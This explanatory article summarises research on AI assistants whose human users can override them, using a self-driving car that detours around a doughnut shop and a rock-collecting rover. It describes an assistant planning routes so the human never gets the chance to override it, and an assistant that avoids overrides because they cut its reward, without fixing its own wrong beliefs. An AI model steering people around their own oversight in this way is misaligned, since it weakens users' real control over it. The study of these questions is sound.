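Their main example is a self-driving car that drives a person past a doughnut shop on the way to a vegan restaurant. She prefers the vegan meal from a distance but gives in to the doughnuts when they are close. Suppose the meal is worth 10 and a doughnut 5, the shop is three steps before the restaurant, and she divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + 2t.

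| Her position | Value of doughnut | Value of meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the shop | 5/21 = 0.24 | 10/27 = 0.37 |
| One step before the shop | 5/3 = 1.67 | 10/9 = 1.11 |

On the direct route, she takes over near the shop if overriding reduces her reward by less than 0.56. Suppose that, ten steps before the shop, the car proposes a detour that avoids it and adds two steps. The meal is then worth 10/31 = 0.32 to her instead of 0.37, so she objects only if overriding reduces her reward by less than 0.05. For any reduction between these two values, the car can reach the restaurant only by the detour.

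In the researchers' simulations, the assistant at first knows neither the human's cost of overriding it nor how steeply she discounts the future, so it treats both as hidden parts of a planning problem. When her cost is moderate, the assistant tries the direct route, she overrides it, and it takes the detour in later episodes. When her cost is low, she overrides every action she disagrees with, and when it is high, she lets the car drive straight past the shop. Although she can always override the assistant, her actual control depends on how much effort overriding takes.

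The assistant updates its belief about the human over time, while her way of reasoning stays fixed. In another simulated task, where she overestimates how often her movements fail, the assistant identified her model within about 10 of 100 steps, from a set of candidates that included it. Çelikok and colleagues don't prove that the players reach a joint optimum. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that she was right about the risks and the assistant was wrong, it learned to perform about as well as she did by avoiding overrides, because they reduced its reward. It did not correct its view of the risks.

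Disagreements are harder to resolve when neither player can see the whole state. In another example, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones, using a sensor that is less reliable from a distance. The human trusts the sensor less than the assistant does, so they draw different conclusions from the same reading. Suppose both start with a probability of 1/2 that a rock is good. The assistant correctly believes that the sensor is right 95% of the time, while the human believes it is right 55% of the time. After one good reading, the assistant is 95% sure that the rock is good, but the human would need 15 good readings in a row to be as sure. Taking that many measurements may take longer than driving to the rock and checking it up close.
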